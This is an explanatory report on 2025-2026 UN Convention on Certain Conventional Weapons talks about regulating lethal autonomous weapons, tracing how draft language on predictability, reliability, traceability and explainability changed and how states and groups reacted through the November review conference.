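The December 2025 draft prohibited states from using lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It also required states to ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. It set no error rate or number of tests.

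Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, recorded that some participants complained in January 2026 that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. A July draft restored it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed that draft for keeping the rule on effects and for requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. But the ICRC regretted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature.

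At the group's last session, which began on 31 August, Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the four terms: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Its delegate argued that people can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if its behaviour is predictable, and can trust that judgement only if the weapon is reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as predicted. Without traceability and explainability, the delegate said, investigators could not establish afterwards what had happened or who was accountable. This answers part of Russia's complaint about the terms' meaning, but leaves testers without a standard for how much of each quality is enough.

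The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Delegates' statements suggest that the language on predictability was kept but weakened. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru praised the requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability on 3 September, while Chile objected that explainability no longer had the same standing. Several countries regretted the loss of a paragraph against states making or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

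The rule on effects that nobody can anticipate also appears to have survived. But Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said it read this and other paragraphs as reflecting existing duties, not creating new ones, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. It took the same view of legal reviews, which each state would conduct according to its own obligations. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

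The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was to make the next decision. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

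The conference, whose talks ran into 21 November, gave the group of experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.

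The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier that week. The same consensus rule will apply when the experts finish their work in 2028. Until states agree on something more specific, each government decides through its own reviews how much testing is enough.
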